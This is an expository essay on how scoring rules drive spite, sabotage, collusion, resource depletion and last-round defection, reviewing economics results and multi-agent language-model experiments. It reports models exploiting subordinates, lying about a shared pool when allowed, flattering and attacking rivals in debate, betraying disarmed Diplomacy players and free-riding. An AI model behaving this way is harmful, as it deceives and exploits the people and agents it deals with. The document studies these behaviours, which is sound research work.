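If two firms each produce 4 units and one switches to 6, its own profit falls from 16 to 12 and its rival's falls from 16 to 8. In the terms used above, c is 4 and h is 8, so the switch raises the firm's score at λ = 1. The switch is spiteful in the sense that the firm gives up profit to hurt its rival, but it isn't exploitative, because buyers' surplus rises from 32 to 50, a gain of 18 that exceeds the firms' combined loss of 12.

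Two firms scored this way also gain nothing by agreeing to restrict output. Each has a lead of 0 with or without a cartel, and a firm that cheats by making 6 units gains a lead of 9. A relative score can thus remove the motive for two firms to collude, but when there are three or more firms, two of them can still work together against another.

Scoring a firm by its lead over a rival also rewards sabotage that benefits nobody. Suppose that after the day's sales, one firm can spend 3 units to break its rival's machine, which is worth 5. Its lead grows by 2, the economy loses 8 and buyers gain nothing. A firm scored by its own profit would leave the machine alone, at least if breaking it had no effect on future sales.

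For any λ, each firm ends up making 12/(3 − λ) units, so an intermediate weight of λ = 0.5 gives 4.8. A negative λ rewards each firm for its rival's profit, which leads both to cut output as colluding firms would. At λ = −1, they make 3 units each, which is the cartel's output.

Whether the extra output is beneficial depends on who receives it. In a version of the example with two boats on a lake instead of two firms, each hour of fishing brings a net return of 12 minus the total hours that both boats fish. The formulas are the same as before, but the catch is sold in a distant market at a fixed price, so buyers don't gain when the boats fish more. Boats that maximise their joint profit fish for 3 hours each, and the total gain is 36. Boats that maximise their own profit fish for 4 hours each, and the total falls to 32. Boats that maximise their lead, the score that gave the firms' customers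 the best outcome, fish for 6 hours each, and the total falls to 0.

### Imitation and selection as hidden comparisons

Agents can behave as if they had a relative score even when no designer has given them one. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed how this can happen among firms with market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the price. Such a firm may give up some profit, and so reduce its own chance of survival, but reduce its rivals' chances by more. An argument associated with Milton Friedman, that firms can be treated as profit-maximisers because the market eliminates the others, can therefore fail in these markets.

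In the two-firm market, a spiteful firm that makes 6 units against a profit-maximising rival's 4 earns 12 to the rival's 8. If the market then removes the poorer firm, the profit-maximiser is eliminated. It would still be the poorer firm if it adapted, because its most profitable reply to an output of 6 is to make 3, which earns it 9 and the spiteful firm 18. A firm committed to spite can therefore end up richer even in absolute terms, as long as its opponent responds by maximising its own profit.

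Market power shrinks as the number of firms grows. With ten firms and the same price rule, profit-maximisers would make about 10.9 units in total. That is close to the 12 units at which price equals cost, so spiteful firms could push the price only a little lower.

*Diagon* (2026) describes a labour market for language-model agents that selects on relative wealth. Each agent hires others for some tasks and bids for tasks that others offer. The hiring agent evaluates the finished work and decides what to pay. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest. An employer that underpays a contractor by 5 units gains 5 and makes the contractor 5 poorer, so its position relative to that contractor improves by 10. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, by contrast, an agent disappeared only when its own money ran out, so its survival didn't depend on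 anyone else's failure. Underpaying may still be unwise in Diagon, because the market records what each agent pays and contractors could learn to avoid employers that underpay.

Imitation can have the same effect without removing anyone. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996; published in *Econometrica* in 1997) considers firms that copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce at the Walrasian level, where price equals the cost of making one more unit. In the two-firm market, that is 6 units each.

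Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, explain why. All the firms receive the same price. If it is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most, so the others copy it and output rises. If it is below cost, the firm that produces the least loses the least, and output falls. In the first case, the leading firm may well have reduced its own profit by expanding, but its imitators see only that it earned more than they did.

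The theory is sensitive to small differences in cost between firms. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, it can remain the most profitable even after moving to a worse output, and the others will copy the move without realising that the firm's lead comes from its lower costs. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that even a tiny cost advantage can move the market through every level of output, provided firms can adjust in small enough steps. In their simulations, an advantage for one firm raised average profits by 35% to 38%, depending on how often firms experimented.

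Unequal costs had less effect on human players. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play in groups of three for 60 rounds, with each student choosing an output between 20 and 40. Producing 20 each would have maximised their joint profit, 30 each was the Nash equilibrium, and 40 each would have left them with no profit. The average choice was 34.1 when all firms had the same costs and 34.7 when one had lower costs, and the most common choice in both cases was 40. Profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level.

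The students were paid for their own points, so their score was absolute. They saw what the others chose and earned after every round, but nobody told them how the game calculated their points, so they had little basis for choosing except to copy others. This lack of information is only part of the explanation. Apesteguia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants knew enough to play the Nash equilibrium, and seeing rivals' results still made them compete harder. If language-model agents respond the same way, a public leaderboard could make an absolute score work much like a relative one.

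*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result on imitation to other games, including shared resources and rent-seeking, in which competitors spend money to win a prize, as lobbyists do. These games have no customers who benefit from the imitation. On the lake described above, the boat that fishes longest brings home the most as long as fishing is worthwhile. The other boat copies it, and both fish longer and longer until neither earns anything.

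### Language models under different scores

The formula predicts that agents scored on their own results should rarely accept a loss to harm a rival without getting something back. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) provides a rough test. Five small language models spend energy whenever they write and earn it by answering multiple-choice questions, which the simulation calls jobs. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units depending on the question's difficulty, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another donates some. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated each version of the experiment five times.

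In the "competitive" condition, agents were prompted to maximise their own energy, which is an absolute score despite the label. In the "cooperative" condition, they were prompted to maximise the combined energy of all agents, which corresponds to λ = −4 in a group of five.

In one version of the experiment, agents could spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, did so, sabotaging four jobs across all the competitive runs and none in the cooperative ones. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents do not appear to prioritise destructive interference even when it takes little energy.

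That description is fair, but we can infer little from it about how the agents would behave if they were scored against each other. An agent that wanted only its own energy gained nothing directly from sabotage. Under an average-rival score with λ = 1, destroying an 800-unit job that one rival would have solved is worth 800/4 = 200 units, twenty times the 10-unit fee. Hansen and colleagues didn't try such a score. The four acts of sabotage may not even have left the agents worse off, since an agent that did nothing for a round also lost 10 units.

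The agents' messages showed subtler signs of self-interest. Agents recommended jobs to one another before choosing their actions, and those in the competitive condition more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one themselves. Such advice can benefit the adviser even under an absolute score, because it keeps rivals away from the job the adviser wants. In the main experiment, agents ended up on the same job more often in the competitive runs, 12.8 times per run compared with 8.6. But when every model paid the same price per token, so that none ran out of energy and none donated, it happened 19.2 times per run in the competitive condition and 20.0 in the other. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in the main experiment.

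The cooperative goal also had drawbacks, because agents that count everyone's energy as their own don't necessarily use it well. Agents never donated in the main competitive experiment, but in the cooperative one the agent running Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations. Almost all the donated energy went to reviving the two largest models, which earned less than half of what they spent. The three smaller models survived every competitive run, but two of them ran out of energy in some of the cooperative runs, and no agent in those runs earned as much energy as it used.

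*House Rules*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, comes closer to testing a relative score. Its simulation, Game of Agents, combines a public chat channel, a marketplace where agents buy and sell code, and a poker tournament that gives each player a skill rating. The researchers could change how the agents were scored, whether buyers could leave reviews, who paid for purchases, and whether agents could see which models the others were running on, while keeping the underlying task the same. They report results from 39 runs and some matched comparisons.

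When the score depended on finishing places, 19 of 291 agent-runs (one agent's record over one run) showed what the study calls extreme laddering, a name that suggests an unusually steep climb through the ratings. The researchers estimated how often this would happen by chance by shuffling the outcomes among the players within each game. They expected about 0.76 cases, so the observed number was 25 times as high.

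The comparison rules out luck but not ability. Shuffling the outcomes treats all players as equally good, so a stronger poker player would also climb further than chance predicts, without harming anyone except by winning. The figure of 25 therefore shows that the placement score produced ladders that chance cannot explain, but it doesn't measure how much more exploitation the score causes. The ladders could come from skill, strategy or the way the ratings add up.

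In the marketplace, with the same cooperative prompt throughout, agents made 12.2 purchases in three hours when reviews were public and 2.5 when there were none. A buyer without reviews has little protection against bad code, so it makes sense to buy less. Under the original payment rule, the buyer paid the seller. When the seller still received the money but the buyer paid nothing, purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0.

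A relative score makes the first of these payment rules particularly unattractive to buyers. In a two-agent market, a purchase at price p reduces the buyer's lead by 2p, because the buyer loses p and its rival gains p. If the purchase is free to the buyer, its lead still falls by p because the rival is still paid. An agent scored by its lead should therefore take free code only if the code is worth more than p to it. Agents in Game of Agents bought far more when purchases were free, which fits their cooperative prompt but would also be unsurprising if they cared only about their own money.

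*House Rules* also reports that showing each agent's model family led one agent to invite others running on the same model to coordinate, but none replied. Identity labels can evidently prompt an agent to propose an alliance, but a single unanswered message is no evidence that such alliances form.

A debate without any money gives clearer evidence on winner-take-all incentives. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had groups of language models answer questions together. The prompt for the competitive version described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, warned that losers would be removed from the platform, and also told the agents to put the task first. Another language model then rated their answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggeration of their own merits and attacks on opponents, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure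 of over-competition.

The following results are for four agents: Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude-Opus-4.

| Task | Over-competition, ordinary → one-winner debate | Accuracy or factuality, ordinary → one-winner debate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a factual answer | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
| Writing a research proposal | 0.25 → 1.15 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 0.27 → 1.18 | 0.50 → 0.26 |

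The figures show accuracy for the first task and factuality for the other two. Factuality is the average rating of the claims in each answer after a check against search results. The agents became much more competitive where there was no single correct answer. In the persuasive essays, their answers drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%. In the research proposals, this drift fell from 25.4% to 17.5%, although Ma and colleagues describe it as consistent.

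The over-competition scores were lower in groups of ten than in groups of four on all three tasks, as the formula predicts for attacks on individual rivals. But the match may be a coincidence, because the larger groups also included six other models, and a contest with one winner doesn't score agents by their rivals' average.

When an impartial judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, over-competition fell on all three tasks. In the four-agent research debates, for example, it fell from 1.15 to 0.55, and factuality rose from 0.10 to 0.21. But accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge and discouraged the speculation that a hard search sometimes requires.

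The prompt introduced a single winner and the threat of removal at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agents could also damage each other's payoffs only through what they said. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition changes how models argue than that it makes them sabotage a rival's business.

Agents can compete even when nothing scores them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had incompatible goals and obstructed one another. Each model was tested in 120 episodes. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

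## Scores that leave out the welfare of an agent's own people

Neither the treasury score nor the lead score in the two-territory game has a term for the population's welfare, so starvation pays under both. A more general score would include such a term:

score = treasury + w × welfare of the agent's own population

The weight w sets how many units of money a unit of welfare is worth. Feeding changes the score by 10w − 4, so it raises the score only if w is greater than 0.4. A designer who leaves welfare out has in effect set w to 0, perhaps without noticing. The agent then has no reason to feed anyone, because food appears in its score only as an expense.

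### People as inputs

In most economies, hungry people also produce less, which gives even a treasury maximiser some reason to feed them. Suppose the two-territory game lasts ten rounds and each agent keeps what it saves. A territory produces 10 units at the start of each round, but 5 fewer if its population went unfed in the round before. If nobody dumps waste, the possible plans include these:

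| Plan | Treasury after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Starve in every round | 55 |
| Feed in every round | 60 |
| Feed in every round except the last | 64 |

Feeding its people takes an agent 4 units now and saves it 5 in the next round, for a net gain of 1 in every round but the last. An agent with discount factor β gains from feeding them only if 5β is greater than 4, so if β is below 0.8, it starves them from the start.

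The agent provides for its people only when doing so benefits its treasury. Suppose half rations cost 2 units and lower the next round's output by 1. The total cost to the treasury is then 3 units, compared with 4 for full rations and 5 for none, so the agent keeps its people permanently half fed. It gives nothing to anyone too old or too ill to work. A score based on territory or output also leaves out people's welfare, and counts them only for their value as soldiers or factory workers. Customers can be in the same position, and a later section describes vending agents that withheld refunds from theirs.

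### The last round

In the final round, an agent that maximises its treasury would not feed its people, because feeding uses 4 units that it has no later round to recover. It would stop feeding them earlier if hunger took longer to reduce output. If the effect took three rounds, for example, it would stop three rounds before the end. An agent can plan this only if it knows when the simulation ends, and many prompts state how many rounds remain.

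Adding welfare to the score but measuring it only once, at the end, can make the problem worse. Suppose w is 1 and hunger lowers the next round's output by 3 units instead of 5, so that feeding people always lowers the final treasury. An agent that feeds its people in every round finishes with a treasury of 60 and a score of 70. An agent that starves them for nine rounds and feeds them in the tenth finishes with a treasury of 69 and a score of 79. Its people have eaten only once in ten rounds, but their measured welfare is as high as if they had eaten in every round. A later section discusses possible remedies, including random endings and welfare terms that cover the whole run.

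### Bosses and kings

No experiment with language models seems to have tested the simplest case yet, in which a ruler is scored on its treasury and can feed or starve a simulated population. The closest experiment is SovSim, the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, where three subordinates depend on what a more powerful agent leaves in a shared pool.

The pool starts at $120 and the game lasts up to twelve rounds. Each subordinate can take up to $30 a round, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The four agents can therefore take $60 a round between them, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. An agent's payoff in each round is:

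(amount it takes ÷ 3) + (amount everyone leaves in the pool ÷ 4)

An extra dollar taken raises the agent's own payoff by 1/3 − 1/4, or about 8 cents, and lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 25 cents. The agent's prompt gives it this formula, which has no term for the 75 cents the others lose.

The simulation has four versions. In the first, four equal citizens choose at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, then a boss sees what they took and chooses under the same $30 limit. In the third, a king moves last and can take everything the three peasants have left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round, truthfully or not, and the peasants see only the announcement.

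All four agents in a game ran on the same model, and each of the eleven models played each version five times. The table gives the average number of rounds the pool lasted.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
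| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok-4.1 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ten of the eleven models kept the pool going to the end of every run when all the agents were equal. Six did so under a boss and two under a king. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to be the cause of the drop, since using neutral labels such as "Agent D" instead made almost no difference to the two models tested with them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

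A pool can last even when the workers do badly. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round while each worker took about $9. The total was $57, so the pool always refilled. On these figures, the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. If the boss had also taken $9, all four would have earned $24. Taking more gained the boss $1.75 a round and cost the three workers $15.75 in total. This is exploitation in the sense used so far, and a designer who checked only whether the pool had survived would miss it.

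Many of the kings took so much that they hurt themselves too. In one run with GPT-4o-mini as king, the peasants left $78 in the pool and the king took $72. It earned $25.50, but the pool collapsed and nobody earned anything again. If it had taken $18, it would have earned $21 and the pool would have refilled. It could have done this for twelve rounds and earned $252 in total, as long as the peasants also held back. Because the king ruined itself along with its peasants, its strategy counts as incompetence rather than exploitation. The same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test. As king, it calculated its payoff for the current round correctly but didn't consider later rounds.

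The peasants also contributed to some of the collapses. In one run, all three o3 peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each of them took the full $30. Across the o3 runs with a king, the peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 68% of their turns and the king in 56%. With Gemini-3.1-Flash, the peasants exceeded that share in every round and the king in only one of twelve. Across all eleven models, the pool tended to last for a shorter time where the dominant agent took a larger fraction of what was left (a correlation of −0.86), but the correlation doesn't distinguish the effect of the king's greed from the effect of the peasants' fear of it.

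GPT-4o's kings, who kept the pool going in every run, show the last-round effect clearly. They took roughly $15 to $20 a round until round 11, then about $75 in round 12. The extra $60 raised the king's payoff by $5 and cost the three peasants $45 between them. One king was still writing about long-term sustainability in round 11, but in round 12 it wrote that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration."

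The same thing seems to have happened among equals. The groups running Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash each earned a combined $920 in every run. That is exactly the total for eleven rounds at the sustainable limit, worth $80 each, plus a final round worth $40 in which all four citizens take $30. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* lists no citizen in the six models of its main analysis as ever taking too much, but by its own figures, Llama's citizens did so in 8.3% of their turns, or one round in twelve. An agent therefore doesn't need to be king to take too much in the last round, though a king can take far more.

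The comparison between the models and people also changes in the last round. In a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker published in 2011, nineteen people played the king and took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first round, the closest to the human average of the six models compared. But the people played only one round and had no future income to protect, so GPT-4o's last round is the better comparison. In that round, its kings took about four times as much as the people did.

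Across six models, kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most kings understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less. The prompt had told them that the announcement didn't need to be true, so this is weak evidence of how often a model would lie without permission. For these models, being able to lie did not significantly shorten the life of the pool, but it raised the king's average share of what the peasants left from 56% to 65%. In the most extreme case, Grok-4.1's payoffs imply that the peasants took nothing in the first round and the king took the whole $120.

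### Scoring welfare against armies

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, had earlier tried putting domestic welfare into the score. They adapted Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. In the standard game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins, and a nation's people have no value apart from the armies they support. In the new version, each player earns welfare points every year:

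welfare points = supply centres held − military units on the board

A nation with five centres earns 4 points if it has one unit and nothing if it has five. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to maximise its own total, and there is no winner.

The language models of the time played more peacefully under these rules than in the standard game, and took far fewer centres by invasion. Most models gradually disbanded their armies. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, although many of the others did no better than players who moved at random. The new rules also removed the single winner and fixed the length of the game, so the welfare term may not fully explain the more peaceful play.

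A single attacker could easily profit from the peace at the other players' expense. Mukobi and colleagues built one that behaved like the other players until those players had ten or fewer units left between them, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a conquest strategy that another program had learned by reinforcement learning. Once it held more than ten centres, or when two years remained, it disbanded its army and collected welfare points. The GPT-4 players failed to defend themselves and kept assuming that the attacker had peaceful motives long after it had begun to invade. The researchers designed the timing of the betrayal themselves. They had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but that worked much less well.

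Conquest still raises a player's score because the score covers only that player's own nation. Keeping a unit on the board for two extra years lowers its owner's score by 2 points. If the unit captures a centre that then counts for five years, the attacker gains 5 points and the victim loses 5, leaving the attacker 3 points ahead and the two nations together 2 points worse off. Even for the player's own people, the welfare term is only a rough measure, since it counts what is left over after military spending, not how people live. An attacker's welfare points rise with every centre it captures.

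Players can exploit the known ending here as well. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game, an agreement to disarm can be stable in almost any year, because the other players can rearm and punish anyone who breaks it. The exception is two years before the end, when a player that breaks the agreement can seize enough undefended centres to profit and the others have no time to retaliate.

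### Sacrificing one's own side

An agent's dependents can also be its teammates. If the prize goes to the best individual score, the objective leaves out the teammates' points, just as a score based on the treasury leaves out the population's welfare.

A team from the University of Southampton used this in 2004 to win a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two programs play the same game many times. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. The tournament also had noise, which sometimes reversed a program's chosen move. Its organisers held it to mark the twentieth anniversary of two famous contests won by tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

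Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how the entry worked. Each program opened with a prearranged sequence of moves that served as a password. Two ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the game. A member that recognised its team leader kept cooperating while the leader defected. Members always defected against strangers, which also held down the scores of the leader's rivals.

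In each round between them, the leader earned 5 points and the member earned 0, when they could have had 3 each. The pair's total fell from 6 to 5, so a team should adopt this arrangement only if it is judged by its best member rather than by its combined points. John Quiggin made the related point, in a comment on *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004), that the claim to have won depended on how one measured success.

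The 2004 rules set no limit on entries, and Rogers and colleagues submitted four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all. (*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a press report, gives 60 programs out of 223 entries, but the team's own count is probably more reliable.) One of the leaders won with 13% more points than the best program from outside the team. In 2005, each institution could enter only 20 programs, and many more researchers entered teams. A Southampton leader still won the noisy contest, by 5%.

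Rogers and colleagues ran test tournaments with eighteen independent strategies and a team made up of a leader and four members that sacrificed points to it. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the members about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. The members did well despite their sacrifice because they gained more from one another than they gave up to the leader. Noise kept disrupting cooperation among the outsiders, while team members could ignore an accidental defection by a program they had recognised. In tournaments without noise, members that sacrifice themselves generally finish near the bottom.

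This also defeated one proposed remedy, a tournament that repeatedly removes the program with the lowest total in order to get rid of the team members that sacrifice themselves. In the noisy version, the tournament removed outsiders instead, and teams of three or more won every time.

The researchers chose the passwords, appointed the leaders and decided who would give way to whom; no program discovered any of this. Two decades earlier, a program called EURISKO had played a larger part in winning a different kind of contest. EURISKO searched for useful rules of thumb and applied them in eight areas, including naval fleet design (Lenat, 1983). Its fleets were for Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design warships under a detailed rulebook and then fight with them.

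According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program designed ships, simulated battles between them, analysed the results, adjusted the fleets and tried again. It found, for example, that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand energy guns. In a passage from *Engines of Creation*, which a Traveller player copied into *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, Eric Drexler says that the fleet won every round of the 1981 national tournament, and quotes Lenat as saying that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played.

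The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again. In the best-known story about that contest, the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the rest. If the story is true, the crews of those ships were in the same position as the starving population, because losing them carried little or no penalty under the rules and keeping them alive slowed the fleet.

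The details are hard to confirm. Pete, a Traveller player who has tried to reconstruct both contests, says accounts disagree about which special rules applied, though he thinks there probably were some in 1982. One document from the time does fit the story. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed letting players abandon damaged ships during a battle. According to a comment on the draft, a fleet's agility would depend only on the ships still in the fighting lines, so abandoning a damaged ship could make the whole fleet more agile. The surviving copy dates from February 1982 and was filed under Lenat's initials, DBL, so he may well have read it.

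In the draft, Housman also proposed that the winner should be the player who had lost the smallest share of the fleet's original value. Abandoned ships would have counted as a total loss, so sacrificing them would still have counted against the player. It isn't clear whether the organisers adopted either proposal, and the document doesn't mention EURISKO. The program's simulated battles probably produced much of the 1981 design, under Lenat's direction. It is less certain that the idea of scuttling damaged ships came from the program, since a person who had read a rule about abandoning them could have had the same idea.

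## Rules that let an agent pass its costs to others

A factory owner who empties waste into a river may also drink from it, so part of the damage comes back. Whether polluting still pays depends on how many others share the water. Suppose an act saves its author b and causes damage D, which falls equally on n agents, including the author. The author's payoff changes by b − D/n, so the act pays when

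b > D/n.

If an act saves the agent b = 4 and causes damage D = 6, shared equally by the group, a lone agent would lose 2 by acting, so it refrains. In a group of three, an agent bears only 2 of the damage from its own act, so it gains 2 by acting whatever the others do. All three therefore act. The total damage is 18, so each agent saves 4 but bears 6, and ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had acted. That loss, D − b, is the same in a group of any size, but the gain from acting grows with the group. With 100 agents, an agent that acts keeps 3.94 of the 4 it saves, after its share of the damage from its own act.

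A polluter harms others only as a by-product and would do even better if the waste vanished. Unlike a saboteur, it doesn't need its rival to lose, so agents have a reason to pollute under an absolute score too.

A relative score, which subtracts λ times the rivals' average from an agent's own result, makes the problem worse. If an agent saves b by causing damage D that is split equally among all n agents, the rivals' average also falls by D/n, so the agent's score changes by b − (1 − λ)D/n. At λ = 1 the damage cancels out, and any saving raises the agent's score, even a single unit saved by ruining the river.

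The interaction rules determine how much of the damage falls on the agent that caused it. In the two-territory game none of it does, because all dumped waste lands on the neighbour. Charges and compensation for damage, which a later section covers, make the agent responsible pay for some of the harm.

### Depleting a shared stock

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation of fisheries, pastures and pollution mentioned earlier. In the fishery, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, they never recover. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, for all twelve months of the simulation.

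A ton left in the lake becomes two tons the next month. An agent that takes one extra ton therefore gains 1 ton, while the group loses 2, and the agent's share of that loss is 0.4 tons. By the formula, the agent comes out ahead, but only if the group cuts its next catch by 2 tons to let the stock recover. If every agent keeps taking 10 tons a month, the shortfall doubles every month and the lake is empty in the seventh. The year's total catch falls from 600 tons to 337, and the agent that took the extra ton catches about 68 tons instead of 120.

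Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in eight of its fifteen runs (53.3%), Claude-3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other eight models in the main comparison never kept it going that long. Four of them exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, which left each agent with an average of 20 units instead of the 120 it could have had.

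These results are now mainly of historical interest, because nearly all the models later tested in SovSim kept a similar pool going when the agents were equal.

The researchers also removed the monthly discussion, using only the four models that had lasted the year in more than 10% of runs, and overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. They said little about enforcing it, and only about 1% of their statements were excuses or dealt with punishment.

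Agents also did better when they were told, in one added sentence, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total gain rose by 29 units. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But the sentence also included the sustainable limit, which many agents had trouble working out, so the improvement may have come as much from having that number as from moral reasoning.

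The researchers tested whether a cooperative group could withstand an outsider. They let four GPT-4o agents establish themselves for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs in fifteen, and the average gain fell from 66 units to 35. In one run the newcomer began with a very large catch and cut back after the others talked to it, but in other runs talking wasn't enough.

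### Punishment, voting and group size

SanctSim, a follow-up from some of the same researchers, lets agents punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the simulation multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the members. The study measures contributions rather than survival because there is no shared stock to deplete.

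An agent that keeps a token instead of contributing it saves 1 token and costs the group 1.6. In a group of seven, the agent bears only 0.23 of that cost, so keeping all 20 tokens leaves it about 15.4 tokens better off than contributing them. If every agent does the same, each ends up 12 tokens poorer than if all had contributed in full.

At the start of every round, agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each member gets another 20 tokens to keep or to spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent gives the target 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as a punishment. If the six other members each spent one token to punish an agent that had contributed nothing, that agent would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained.

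In the table, an agent is a free rider in any round when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
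| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Reasoning models contributed less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation. Although the prompt set no goal, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff," which was correct for a single round. But the study's title claims more than its table supports. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode, and the results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each.

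It is also hard to attribute the cooperation to punishment. People in the original human experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o had no free riders although it hardly punished. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to prevent free riding, or GPT-4o may have contributed anyway. Because the agents chose their own group, the study can't separate the effect of sanctions from differences between the agents that chose them and those that didn't.

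*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, reports a cleaner test, although its agents followed fixed rules and were not language models. Ten agents fished a shared stock and could give up some of their own payoff to punish anyone who exceeded the group's limit. When the researchers switched punishment off after fifteen rounds, the stock collapsed sooner.

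With language models, Gupta and colleagues varied two other conditions, whether agents could vote on a shared rule and whether they could see how well others were doing, which let them imitate the most successful. Nobody told the agents how their actions led to payoffs. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved, and lasted at most 50 rounds.

Groups that could neither observe their peers nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds, compared with an overall average of 21.0. Groups that could only observe their peers lasted 17.6, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. Among agents given selfish starting beliefs, groups with voting alone lasted 38.2 rounds and did better than groups with both voting and imitation. As with the two fishing boats described earlier, imitation can spread overfishing, so a group may be better off not knowing who is catching the most. But voting isn't a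 general remedy, since GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, against 32.3 for the other two models tested.

Where fish grew back quickly, some groups of smaller models with altruistic starting beliefs caught so few that a member starved.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They instructed three language models to write strategies that served either the group or the individual player, and to turn those strategies into short programs. The programs played without communicating and received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. 512 simulated users then each picked a model and an instruction, and tended to copy users who had earned more.
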